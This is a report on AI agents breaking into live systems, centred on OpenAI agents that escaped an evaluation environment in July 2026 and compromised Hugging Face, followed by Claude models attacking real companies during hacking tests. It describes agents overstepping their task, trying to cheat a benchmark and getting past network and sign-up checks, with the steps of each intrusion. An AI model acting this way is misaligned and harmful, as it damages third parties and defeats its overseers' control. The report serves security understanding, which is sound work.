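# How frontier AI models find new attack paths in live systems without source code

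## What it means to attack a system without its source code

Source code is the text programmers write to create software. Anyone who can read it can follow how a program checks a password, which inputs it treats specially and where the programmers made mistakes. Companies generally keep the code of their online services private, so an intruder, or a tester hired by the owner to act as one, usually has to work from the outside by watching how the system behaves. This has long been slow work for skilled people, but AI models that can operate a command line or a browser now do some of it. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in July 2026 that an intrusion by its own models had made clear that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems without source-code access. Most of the words in that claim have a technical meaning, and some have more than one.

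### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. Even a program with faultless code can become vulnerable if it is installed badly. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Developing one can take much more work than finding the vulnerability. The most serious effect is often remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's computer over a network.

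A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone finds or uses it. Attackers can often do without one, because known flaws still work on machines that haven't been patched. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews the evidence on language models in vulnerability research, cites earlier work in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines.

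An attack path is a sequence of flaws, credentials and permissions that leads from a starting point to a goal. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) gives a small example. An attacker at a user's workstation wants full control of a database on the other side of a firewall, where there is a file server and a database server. On one route, the attacker first exploits a flaw in the file server's login service to run commands there. The attacker then tricks the database server into trusting the file server and gets in as an ordinary user. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in this way is called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker exploits a flaw on the database server to go from ordinary user to full rights, which is called privilege escalation.

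Singhal and Ou's diagram contains two more routes to the same goal, one of which bypasses the file server. Repairing the login service closes only the first route. But all three end with the same flaw on the database server, so repairing that flaw stops the attacker from gaining full rights by any of them. Examining each flaw separately would not reveal this.

A live system is a system in real use, with real data, as opposed to a copy that somebody built for a test.

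The remaining two terms concern the attacker. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or browser. Lbath and colleagues use the word only for a system that plans and runs a task itself, not for one that just carries out steps a person has specified. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and checks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. "The model found a flaw" is therefore nearly always shorthand for a model and a harness finding it together, and the same model might have found nothing in a worse harness.

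### Working from the outside

In white-box testing the tester has the source code in hand. In black-box testing the tester has only the system's inputs and outputs.

In black-box testing, the tester sends an ordinary or unusual input and records the text of the reply, any error, and perhaps how long the reply took. From this the tester infers which components the system uses and forms a hypothesis, for example that the site checks a customer's rights on the page that displays an invoice but not on the page that prints it. The tester then sends an input whose result will differ depending on whether the hypothesis is right, and uses that result, even if the hypothesis was wrong, to narrow the possibilities for the next one.

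NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes the same cycle on a larger scale in penetration testing, where testers imitate real attackers. Testers return to discovery after an attack because even an exploit that falls short of the goal often reveals something about the network or gives them a foothold from which they can see more of it. The outsider in NIST's account starts with little beyond a range of network addresses and "works entirely from assumptions". The tester can find some facts on public web pages. Many services also send their name and version number to anyone who connects, and the tester can compare these with databases of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners do that comparison quickly but produce many false alarms. According to NIST, people working by hand can find new or obscure flaws that scanners miss, but much more slowly.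 Part of the interest in AI agents is presumably the hope, or the fear, that they could apply something like human judgement at closer to a scanner's speed.

A tester can use several substitutes for the missing source code. Documentation describes what the system should do, so the tester can look for places where it does something else. An error message may contain the name of a software library or a fragment of the instruction that failed. If the library is public, the tester can download it and read that part of the system's code. If the owner distributes the program itself, the tester can study the binary, the compiled file of machine instructions that a computer runs. A decompiler translates a binary back into something like source code, usually without the programmers' comments and often without their names for variables and functions.

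These substitutes leave three difficulties. The first is the size of the search. According to the foreword of OWASP's *WSTG*, a testing guide from a foundation for web security, there are endless ways an attacker might make an application break, so nobody can try them all. If the program rejects any input longer than ten characters, someone who reads the code can skip most of these attempts, but an outsider has to find the limit by testing.

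The second difficulty, and perhaps the worst, is limited feedback. An attacker with a private copy of the program can pause it while it runs and inspect its memory. A closed service may return the same blank error page whether an attempt nearly worked or had no chance, so the attacker cannot tell which attempts to refine.

The third is confirming that a flaw exists. A tester can infer from a version number that a flaw may be present, but the owner may have fixed it without changing the number. NIST treats exploiting the flaw as the way to confirm it, but doing so can damage a live system.

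NIST judges white-box testing to be more efficient and cheaper than black-box testing for finding flaws in custom software. But reading an application's source code does not expose defects in the interfaces between components, or problems introduced when the program is compiled or configured at installation. A black-box tester works on the system as it actually runs, including any mistakes the installer made. How much the lack of source code matters therefore depends on the kind of flaw. It is a serious handicap in finding a subtle memory error deep inside a program, but much less of one in finding a password that someone left in a public file.

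### Degrees of access to code

It is more useful to treat access to code as a scale than as a yes-or-no condition, because official definitions differ on what "no source code" rules out. NIST's glossary entry for *black box testing* gives a definition under which the tester knows nothing of the internal structure. Its 2008 guide applies the term to techniques that work on a compiled program without knowledge of its source. A tester who spends a month decompiling that program therefore meets the guide's definition but not the glossary's.

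Attackers have the least access to a closed service, which runs on the owner's machines. Nobody outside has a copy of any part of the program, so an attacker sees only its replies.

The next case is a closed program whose binary the attacker can study, such as commercial desktop software or the software inside many routers. The source is secret, but the attacker can run the program privately, take it apart and rehearse against it as often as they like. This removes most of the trouble with feedback and confirmation, but the attacker has to do the laborious work of reading machine instructions.

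A large share of the modern web probably consists of private services built on open-source parts. The owner's code is secret, but the web server, the database and dozens of libraries beneath it are public. An attacker who identifies those parts can read their code and look for flaws in it, or for well-known mistakes in how people connect them. Language models may have an advantage here because their training data may have included the code of popular libraries. A model that is given no code in a test may therefore still know some of the code the system runs on.

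At the other end, the attacker has the full source code, either because the program is open source or because a company has shared its private code for testing. The attacker still may not know how a particular owner has configured the program or which version is running.

The order is only rough. A binary contains the whole program but is hard to read, while an attacker facing a service built on open-source parts can easily read some of its code. Which helps more depends on where the flaw is. An attacker's access can also change during the attack. Someone who breaks into a closed service may find its source code on the server, and the rest of the attack then becomes white-box.

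### Two small flaws in a ticket office

An invented example shows how flaws combine. A theatre sells tickets through a website. An outside supplier built the seating plan, and the theatre's own programmers wrote the "Resend my tickets" page.

The seating plan has a flaw that a reviewer would rate as minor. When a visitor clicks on a taken seat, the screen shows only the word "sold", but the server also sends the booking reference to the browser. The reference is a string of random characters with no name or card number attached, so leaking it seems to reveal nothing.

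The resend page also has a flaw. It takes a booking reference and an e-mail address and sends the tickets to that address without checking that it belongs to the buyer. A reviewer might give this flaw a low rating too, reasoning that nobody can guess a long random reference, so whoever enters one must be the buyer.

Together the two flaws let a stranger click on any sold seat and have the tickets sent to themselves. Each flaw was rated low because of an assumption that the other makes false. The leak would be harmless if a reference gave no access to anything, and the lax resend page would be tolerable if references stayed secret.

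A black-box tester working with the theatre's permission could find this without reading any code. She makes two bookings under different names and clicks on one of her own seats in the seating plan. She recognises the string from her confirmation e-mail in the server's reply. She suspects that it works as a key, so she asks the resend page to send the second booking's tickets to the first booking's address. The tickets arrive, which confirms the attack path. Both bookings are hers, so no other customer loses anything.

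A list of single flaws would miss this combination. The theatre's list would have two entries marked "low", possibly pages apart, and a sensible manager would start with the entries marked "high". OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) has a heading for each flaw (broken access control for the resend page, arguably insecure design for the seating plan) but none for the pair. Singhal and Ou pointed out that counting vulnerabilities cannot establish how secure a network is, and that standard severity scores treat each flaw in isolation. Janse van Rensburg (2018), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes attackers combining seemingly inconsequential vulnerabilities into damaging attacks. Diagrams like Singhal and Ou's are meant to solve this problem, but he also notes that they rely heavily on data that people collected for other purposes. For the theatre, somebody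 would have had to record exactly what the seating plan leaks and what the resend page accepts, and people rarely record such details about flaws they consider trivial.

Source code might not have revealed the theatre's flaw either. A reviewer with only the theatre's half of the code would see a page that relies on a secret reference, which looks reasonable. The mistake is in how two components from different makers work together. Someone who had both halves and thought to compare them might well have found it sooner than the tester did.

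### Four properties to keep apart

The claim that an AI broke into a real system without access to its source code can describe very different feats. These feats vary independently in four properties, which this report uses to assess every case that follows.

An attack can involve a new flaw or only a new combination of known flaws. If the theatre already had both flaws on its list, neither was a zero-day when the tester combined them, but the path was still new. An attacker can also use a zero-day as one step in an otherwise routine break-in. Neither kind of novelty is a reliable measure of difficulty. It is easier to check whether a flaw is new than whether a combination is, because public databases record vulnerabilities individually, so a claim to have found a new combination is harder to refute.

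The second property is how much code the attacker could read, which can be rated on the scale above. Each step of a path needs its own rating, since one step may go through a closed service and the next through a public library.

The third question is whether the target is live and defended. NIST advises testers to consider working on a copy where a test could do harm, but warns that copies usually differ from the real system in ways that hide vulnerabilities. An attack that works on a copy may also fail on the original. This doubt is stronger for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. Lbath and colleagues class results on targets built or seeded for an evaluation as benchmark evidence, not as achievements on real software. A live system is also not necessarily defended. A real company's server may run for months with nobody reading its logs, while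 a simulation can include defenders who respond within minutes.

The last property is how much of the work a human directed. Lbath and colleagues measure this with a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation, defining each level by the work left to the person. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A1 it only gives advice, and a person does all the work. At A2 the person specifies each step and the system executes it. At A3 the system plans and runs the whole task, but someone still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target with no intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets and keeps working across many of them over long periods. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. Lbath and colleagues apply the scale to finding, proving and repairing flaws. They leave out what an attacker does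 next, such as intrusion into a network, because they see no comparable way to check whether the result is correct. Applying the scale to a whole attack path therefore goes beyond its intended use. For example, an agent may find its own way through a network at something like A4 after a person has picked the target, supplied a first password and written much advice into the harness about where to look.

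## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets uploaded by other people. OpenAI cited tests on simulated networks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and argued that the incident showed the same abilities in real settings. It concluded from the incident that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems without ...". It didn't explain which path it considered novel, or which source code the models had lacked.

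Most of the detail comes from other documents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an AI agent whose owner the company had not yet identified. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a timeline the company reconstructed from its own logs and logs the agents left on a machine they had taken over. In August OpenAI published a technical report that lists the main events, timed to the minute.

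### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, models write exploits for known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from customers, and the models themselves refused less than the versions on sale. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist with its work and to collaborate with other agents.

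The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents reached the internet through a zero-day in JFrog Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. On 9 July they took over an online code-execution service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and they used it as their base for the rest of the attack.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's datasets and solutions, and OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, 700 of which joined the attack. The reviewers thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked,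 not to steal the answers. Either way, nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target or prepared it for a test.

### The stages of the break-in

The agents began with leaked credentials. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, in a public dataset on the site. The agent checked that the accounts could upload files and shared the tokens with the other agents. The tokens let them publish material under the users' names but did not give them access to Hugging Face's internal machines. An account of their own would presumably have worked too, but opening one may have been difficult for a program. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction that outside researchers published in September from traces the agents had left in public, describes the agents' attempts to get past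 the puzzles that websites use to stop automated sign-ups.

The next stage exploited the way Hugging Face previews datasets. Programs called workers, which run inside its production system, open the datasets that people upload and show the first rows to visitors. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset in a format that lets one file refer to data stored in another. The reference pointed to files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned their contents as though they were part of the dataset. This type of flaw is called file disclosure. The agents now had credentials for the production system, although they had not yet run any command on Hugging Face's machines.

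The agents had first tried to make the worker fetch secrets from Hugging Face's cloud provider, according to an analysis by Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks. A list of permitted addresses blocked those attempts, and the agents turned to local files instead, as a human black-box tester would have done.

An agent achieved remote code execution about eleven and a half hours after the file disclosure. Some datasets come with a configuration file, and the worker used templates to fill in parts of it, such as a folder name within a longer path. But the worker also evaluated other expressions that an uploader put in the template, including ones that led to operating-system commands. This kind of flaw is called template injection. One agent established, without running a command, that the attack would work. An agent then ran the first command at 16:07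 UTC.

The people who cleaned up after the intrusion noticed this caution. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. Fortune also reports that the agent used an option that simulates an action without carrying it out.

The agents then escalated their privileges. Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each worker runs in a pod, a compartment meant to isolate it from other programs on the same machine. Before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a compromised worker's permissions to enter a more privileged compartment, and from there it gained full control of the machine running it. Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to get what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent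 access to a connected cluster, although at that point it could only list the cluster's contents. Early on 12 July, agents created pods in two other connected clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents moved between systems almost entirely by using stolen credentials. They collected keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging, private network and code repositories, and used one key to reach systems where they could find the next. For example, network restrictions blocked outside access to the code repositories, but the agents got past them with a stolen key for the private network. On 13 July they downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code.

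### What the numbers cover

The number that news reports repeat most often is 17,600 actions. The interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613, which are the actions from 9 to 13 July that investigators could recover. They include the agents' work on the Modal customer's machine, so not all of them took place inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 7,677 actions on 11 July and about 12,700 over the three days to which OpenAI dates the compromise. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune.

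OpenAI counted 41 compromised workers, meaning workers on which the agents ran code. These were not 41 separate achievements, because once the template injection worked on one worker, it could be expected to work on others running the same software.

Hugging Face also reported that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets. It first said, according to Axios, that the five held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. In the version that Schneier (2026) reprinted a few days later in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it said only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks. The figure covers only customer content, so it excludes the four repositories, the credentials and the operational records that the agents read. OpenAI's August report also mentions agents reading rows from a private dataset and ten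 protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset, but it doesn't specify whether these are among the five.

### Where the companies' accounts differ

OpenAI and Hugging Face at first seemed to describe different break-ins. In its July announcement, OpenAI attributed the remote code execution to "stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities". Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset and mentioned credentials only as something the attacker collected afterwards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called Hugging Face's version a "materially different attack path". Salivio (2026) reported in *OpenAI AI model escapes test rig in Hugging Face hack* that the attack had not required credentials for initial access.

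The August report resolves most of the conflict. The agents had user tokens that had been exposed publicly before they uploaded anything, but the dataset got them inside. Hugging Face's description of initial access therefore seems better, since uploading datasets is an intended use of the site. OpenAI's phrase better fits the later stages, when the agents used credentials stolen from the production system.

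Hugging Face also revised its account. On 16 July it described two ways of executing code on a worker, but the 27 July timeline describes one of them as a way of reading files, and OpenAI's report agrees with the revision. This affects the source-code claim because the agents could read files on the worker for half a day before they ran their first command there, and some of those files could have helped them work out how to run it.

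The accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code are harder to reconcile. On 16 July Hugging Face stated that its software supply chain was "verified clean", specifying that it meant container images (packaged programs ready to run) and published packages. According to OpenAI's August report, agents had modified a private source repository on 13 July and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code). This triggered the repository's automated checks, which ran a small program belonging to the agents that contacted an outside address. The pull request never led to a merge or a release.

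Both statements can be true, because Hugging Face had checked what it shipped, whereas OpenAI described an attempt further upstream. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face itself had found that the agent could change private source code. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an attacker could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped. Anyone who read only the 16 July disclosure could easily have missed this.

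### Which flaws were new

The clearest zero-days were in Artifactory, not at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes at least four that its agents exploited. One let them reach the internet. Another, in how Artifactory renewed access tokens, let them turn ordinary rights into an administrator's. A third let them save their own program under a trusted program's name in Artifactory's cache, where it keeps copies of outside files. The fourth was unsafe processing of data inside software packages, which gave them remote code execution on the Artifactory server.

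Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for a new version of Artifactory. These were not all zero-days used in the attack, because OpenAI also had its models search Artifactory during the review that followed and reported those findings to JFrog, which makes Artifactory for many companies. The four used in the attack are still substantial. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches, so a company other than OpenAI has confirmed them.

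The file disclosure and the template injection at Hugging Face meet the definition of a zero-day, because Hugging Face evidently did not know about either flaw and closed both only after the attack. Both were familiar kinds of mistake, however, and some readers may take "zero-day" to imply a new kind. A data format that can refer to outside files is convenient for a scientist working with her own data, and a template that can evaluate expressions is convenient for the programmer who wrote it. They became dangerous because Hugging Face's workers accepted both from strangers. OpenAI called the Hugging Face flaws zero-days in July, but in its August report it used the term only for flaws in Artifactory. Agents also found a memory error that made a worker return a small piece of its memory, and OpenAI does not specify whether anyone had known of it before.

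Much of the remaining path required no undiscovered flaw. The 14 user tokens were public, as was a password for an account on another storage service, where the agents kept files. The Modal customer's service had no login. Inside Hugging Face, the agents mostly used valid credentials that gave more access than they should have. The only clear use of a published vulnerability came on 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack, when agents adapted an existing Linux exploit to gain control of one of OpenAI's own machines.

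The agents found new flaws and put together an attack path that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had used before. The path is a weaker achievement than the phrase "novel attack paths" suggests, because every company connects its systems differently, so almost any intrusion into a large network follows a path that is new in some detail. The evidence for real discovery is the Artifactory flaws and the two ways the agents found to abuse the worker.

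### How much code the agents could read

The weakest part of OpenAI's claim is "without source-code access". Hugging Face's production service was private, but the flaws the agents exploited were closely tied to public software. The template injection involved two open-source projects: fsspec, a library for reading files in different kinds of storage, and Jinja2, a template engine. The malicious dataset was in HDF5, a format whose specification and main software library are also public. Hugging Face develops its own datasets library in the open too. So a model could have known a good deal about how each part behaved, leaving it to guess only how Hugging Face had combined them.

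The worker disclosed files that gave the agent secrets, tokens and "the worker's own source", according to the summary that Schneier reprinted. Elastic's analysis includes the same detail. OpenAI's report describes the files as confidential information, including credentials, and does not mention source code. If Hugging Face is right, and it is in the best position to know what was on its machine, the agents had access to at least part of the private code before they achieved remote code execution.

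It remains unclear whether an agent used that code to find the template injection. The timing allows it, since an agent sent the request that first disclosed files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and agents had the template attack ready at 15:31. According to OpenAI's list of events, they were also going through the source of one of Hugging Face's storage components and its permission settings at 15:17. But fsspec's documentation and public code might have been enough. One could also fairly defend OpenAI's wording on the grounds that the agents started without the private code and obtained it themselves. Because they may have used it, however, the most serious step at Hugging Face, which gave them control of a worker, is not clean evidence of black-box discovery.

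The file disclosure is a better example. No one has reported that the agents had private Hugging Face code when they found it, and the failed attempts before it look like the trial and error of outside testing. The agents still got more feedback than many services give, because the worker returned the contents of whatever file it opened instead of a blank error page.

The same question arises for Artifactory, and nobody has answered it publicly. JFrog supplies Artifactory as a program that customers can run on their own machines, as OpenAI did, so an attacker with a copy could decompile it. OpenAI's report does not cover whether the agents had a copy, decompiled one or worked only from the server's replies. From 26 June to 4 July, agents could run commands on the Artifactory server with the rights of the Artifactory service. A service can normally read its own program files, so they had an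 opportunity to examine the program. OpenAI then took that server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one on 6 July. The agents exploited three of the four zero-days on the rebuilt server. They may have found these three purely from outside, but OpenAI has published no evidence of this.

For much of the attack, the lack of source code hardly mattered, because a stolen key works whether or not its holder has read the program that accepts it. Inside Hugging Face, the agents got from the first worker to the code repositories mostly by finding keys and permissions. Kubernetes is open source and its documentation is public, but the agents had to learn Hugging Face's particular setup by exploring it.

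### A live target and no human operator

The agents attacked a live system, where they ran code on production machines, read real data and collected working credentials. This makes the case more informative than a successful attack on a copy would be.

It is less clear how well Hugging Face had defended itself. "A production environment with ordinary defences" would be a safer description than OpenAI's "hardened production environments". The list of permitted addresses stopped the first attempts on the worker, and Hugging Face refused a GPT-5.6 Sol agent's request for broader information about a cluster. The company also detected and stopped the intrusion. But a program that opened files from strangers held credentials for the production system. The attack also ran over a weekend, and one of the improvements Hugging Face announced afterwards was an alert that reaches a responder within minutes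 on any day of the week, so it presumably had nothing that reliable before.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the attack had no human operator. People at OpenAI had given the agents a different task and computers to do it on. The agents decided that Hugging Face was worth attacking, found the tokens and the flaws, and kept going for days. This comes close to A5, the level on Lbath and colleagues' scale at which a system also chooses its own targets. However, that comparison depends on what counts as the system. Individual agents worked on separate runs of the test, and what persisted for days was the collection of notes, stolen credentials and working exploits they left for one another.

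### A critical shift or a familiar path

OpenAI's August report calls the abilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape". That argument does not depend on any single technique being new. Companies have long planned their defences on the assumption that a sophisticated attack needs skilled people, who get tired and can follow only a few leads at once. Agents can try many routes in parallel and share whatever works. They can also combine weaknesses that look minor when reviewed separately, like the two in the theatre example. In one weekend, the agents dealt with a file format feature, a template engine, a cluster's permissions and a private network's keys, which all fall under different specialities.

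Hugging Face, which had the least reason to overpraise OpenAI's models, supports part of this. The company concludes in its timeline that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", as quoted by Willison. According to his summary, the company believes a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits, but more slowly. The remark about ordinary weaknesses seems important. A company might leave a hundred small flaws unrepaired because it expects no attacker to have the patience to try them all. An attacker that can try them all makes leaving them riskier, even if it discovers nothing new.

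Some commentators reply that any defender should have recognized the attack. Elastic calls its path "familiar." *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, a commentary from Akamai, which sells network security, divides the attack into seven steps and finds that each was already in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. It argues that none of them would have surprised anyone in a penetration-testing report from 2015. In one step, the agents found a single credential that gave access to everything when it should have given access to one thing. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run service that tracks attacks, makes a similar case. It says exposed credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code, and it recommends old remedies such as isolating the machines that run untrusted code and giving each credential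 as few rights as possible. On this view, the incident is mostly evidence of poor isolation at both companies.

Akamai's catalogue argument cannot show, however, that the agents discovered nothing. MITRE sorts attacks by what the attacker does, so exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing program falls under the same entry whether the flaw is ten years old or an agent found it that morning. The Artifactory zero-days would also fall under an existing category. The argument can show that defenders need no new theory of intrusion, and OpenAI concedes this when it writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

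The sceptics have a stronger case when they question how much discovery the attack required. If Hugging Face's workers had held no valuable credentials, the file disclosure would have yielded little, and the template injection would have given the agents control of a machine but no credentials to move beyond it. They might have found another way, but this case does not show whether they would have. The intrusion supports a claim that the agents worked quickly and independently, and a more modest claim about their ability to find new flaws.

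### Conditions that limit the inference

The agents worked under conditions that most attackers would struggle to reproduce. OpenAI reports that they used substantial computing power just to reach the internet. Some were allowed to do far more reasoning than OpenAI's products permit, and an agent's chance of taking part in the attack could rise with how much it reasoned. OpenAI has not said what any of this cost, so it is hard to say which criminals or governments could afford the same effort.

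Having the safeguards off also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the harness and instructions that customers get with Codex, its coding tool. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could then fall by more than 99 percent. But these experiments measured what the models do without being told to attack, not what they could do for someone who told them to attack and had bypassed the safeguards.

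Because the agents shared findings, it is difficult to say how capable any one of them was. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the template injection and ran code on a different worker, which is much easier than finding the flaw. OpenAI attributes the main chain of attack to the research prototype, which it has since deactivated. The evidence that "advanced models" can make such discoveries therefore comes mainly from one model that outsiders cannot test.

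The prototype also had prior practice, unlike a hired tester seeing a product for the first time. OpenAI's agents had been probing Artifactory since at least May, and OpenAI trained the prototype during that period. This practice may help explain why the most convincing zero-days were in Artifactory.

The incident shows that this kind of attack can succeed, but not how often it would. OpenAI mentions that the agents also made a variety of unsuccessful attempts at exploitation, but it has not published how many systems they tried or how many they failed to breach. One successful intrusion can't establish Willison's conclusion that the best models, without guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found".

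## Other intrusions into real systems by AI agents

After OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. By late September 2026, Meta and Google had also confirmed intrusions by their models, and OpenAI had disclosed another. Criminals and state-backed hackers have also used AI models to attack systems deliberately. Most of the agents whose methods are known got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials or simple flaws, which are much less sophisticated methods than the discoveries OpenAI described.

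Most of the unplanned intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester invents a company, hides a piece of text (the flag) on one of its machines and tells an agent to break in and retrieve it. The agents could reach real systems because the testers had left internet access open, usually by mistake.

### Claude's four incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs that led to an intrusion, four of them at the same company. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. All four incidents came from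 exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that several AI developers hire to test their models.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the fictional company without finding the flag, then came across the real company's website. About 25 actions later it was downloading the e-mail addresses of the site's users, and it went on to delete a user's account and copy chat histories. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

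Anthropic doesn't describe the individual flaws in this company's site. It attributes the three July incidents to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and parts of a service that don't require a login, and states that Claude "did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities". The run supports this, since Claude worked for 1,800 actions on an exercise that specialists had designed to be difficult but got into the real company's site within a couple of dozen. This difference is at least as much evidence of the site's weak security as of Claude's skill. Claude also found accounts on the site that Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left behind.

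Claude Mythos 5, a later model, tried a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the target will install. According to a document in the exercise, an employee of the fictional company would install a certain Python package, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Within 70 actions the model had decided to publish a malicious package under that name, but it needed more than 1,300 further actions to get an account and publish it.

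PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database.

PyPI worked as intended, since anyone may publish there. The weakness was at the security company, whose scanner ran a stranger's code where it could reach valuable credentials. Hugging Face had made much the same mistake with the programs that opened its users' datasets. Claude hadn't targeted the security company and, according to Anthropic, didn't know the company existed when it published the package. Claude was extraordinarily persistent in trying to open an account, but it found a victim partly by luck.

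The third incident comes closest to black-box discovery. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines for a replacement and attacked several of them. In September Anthropic first wrote that the model had got into several, then corrected this to one. The model got into the affected company's web application partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page, which programmers use to diagnose errors and should hide from the public. It also used SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text on a website and the database treats part of it as a command.

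If the company had written the application itself and didn't know about the SQL injection flaw, the flaw was technically a zero-day, and the model found it from outside. It would be a very ordinary zero-day, since programmers have known about SQL injection for decades and automated scanners routinely look for it. It is also unclear whether the model saw any source code. The debug page may have displayed some, because such pages often show fragments of a program or its settings, but Anthropic mentions only credentials.

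In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it found an outside party's machine that it could access, though Anthropic doesn't say how. A file on the machine contained a password that gave the model administrator rights. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. It stopped when it reached the test's limit on how much text it could process.

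### Who chose the victims

Nobody at Anthropic steered these runs, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the company had told the models to break into something, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The intrusions therefore fall between levels A4 and A5 of the automation scale that Lbath and colleagues proposed. A person had supplied a target, as at A4, and the model then attacked a different one, which resembles A5 but may only have been a mistake.

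The extent to which Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones is disputed, and Anthropic has changed its own account. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this claim as too strong to base on the model's own statements. The company had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

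Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed part of that run with a notice saying access was not permitted, the model mostly left the site alone.

The internal research model also stopped after it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

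These experiments show what the models were willing to do, not whether they can find new flaws. But they matter for what "autonomous" means here. An agent that enters the wrong company's systems while following an instruction to hack is less autonomous in choosing its victim than OpenAI's agent, which worked out that Hugging Face might hold what it needed.

The targets were live, but it is less clear how well they were defended. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

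### The same test company's other clients

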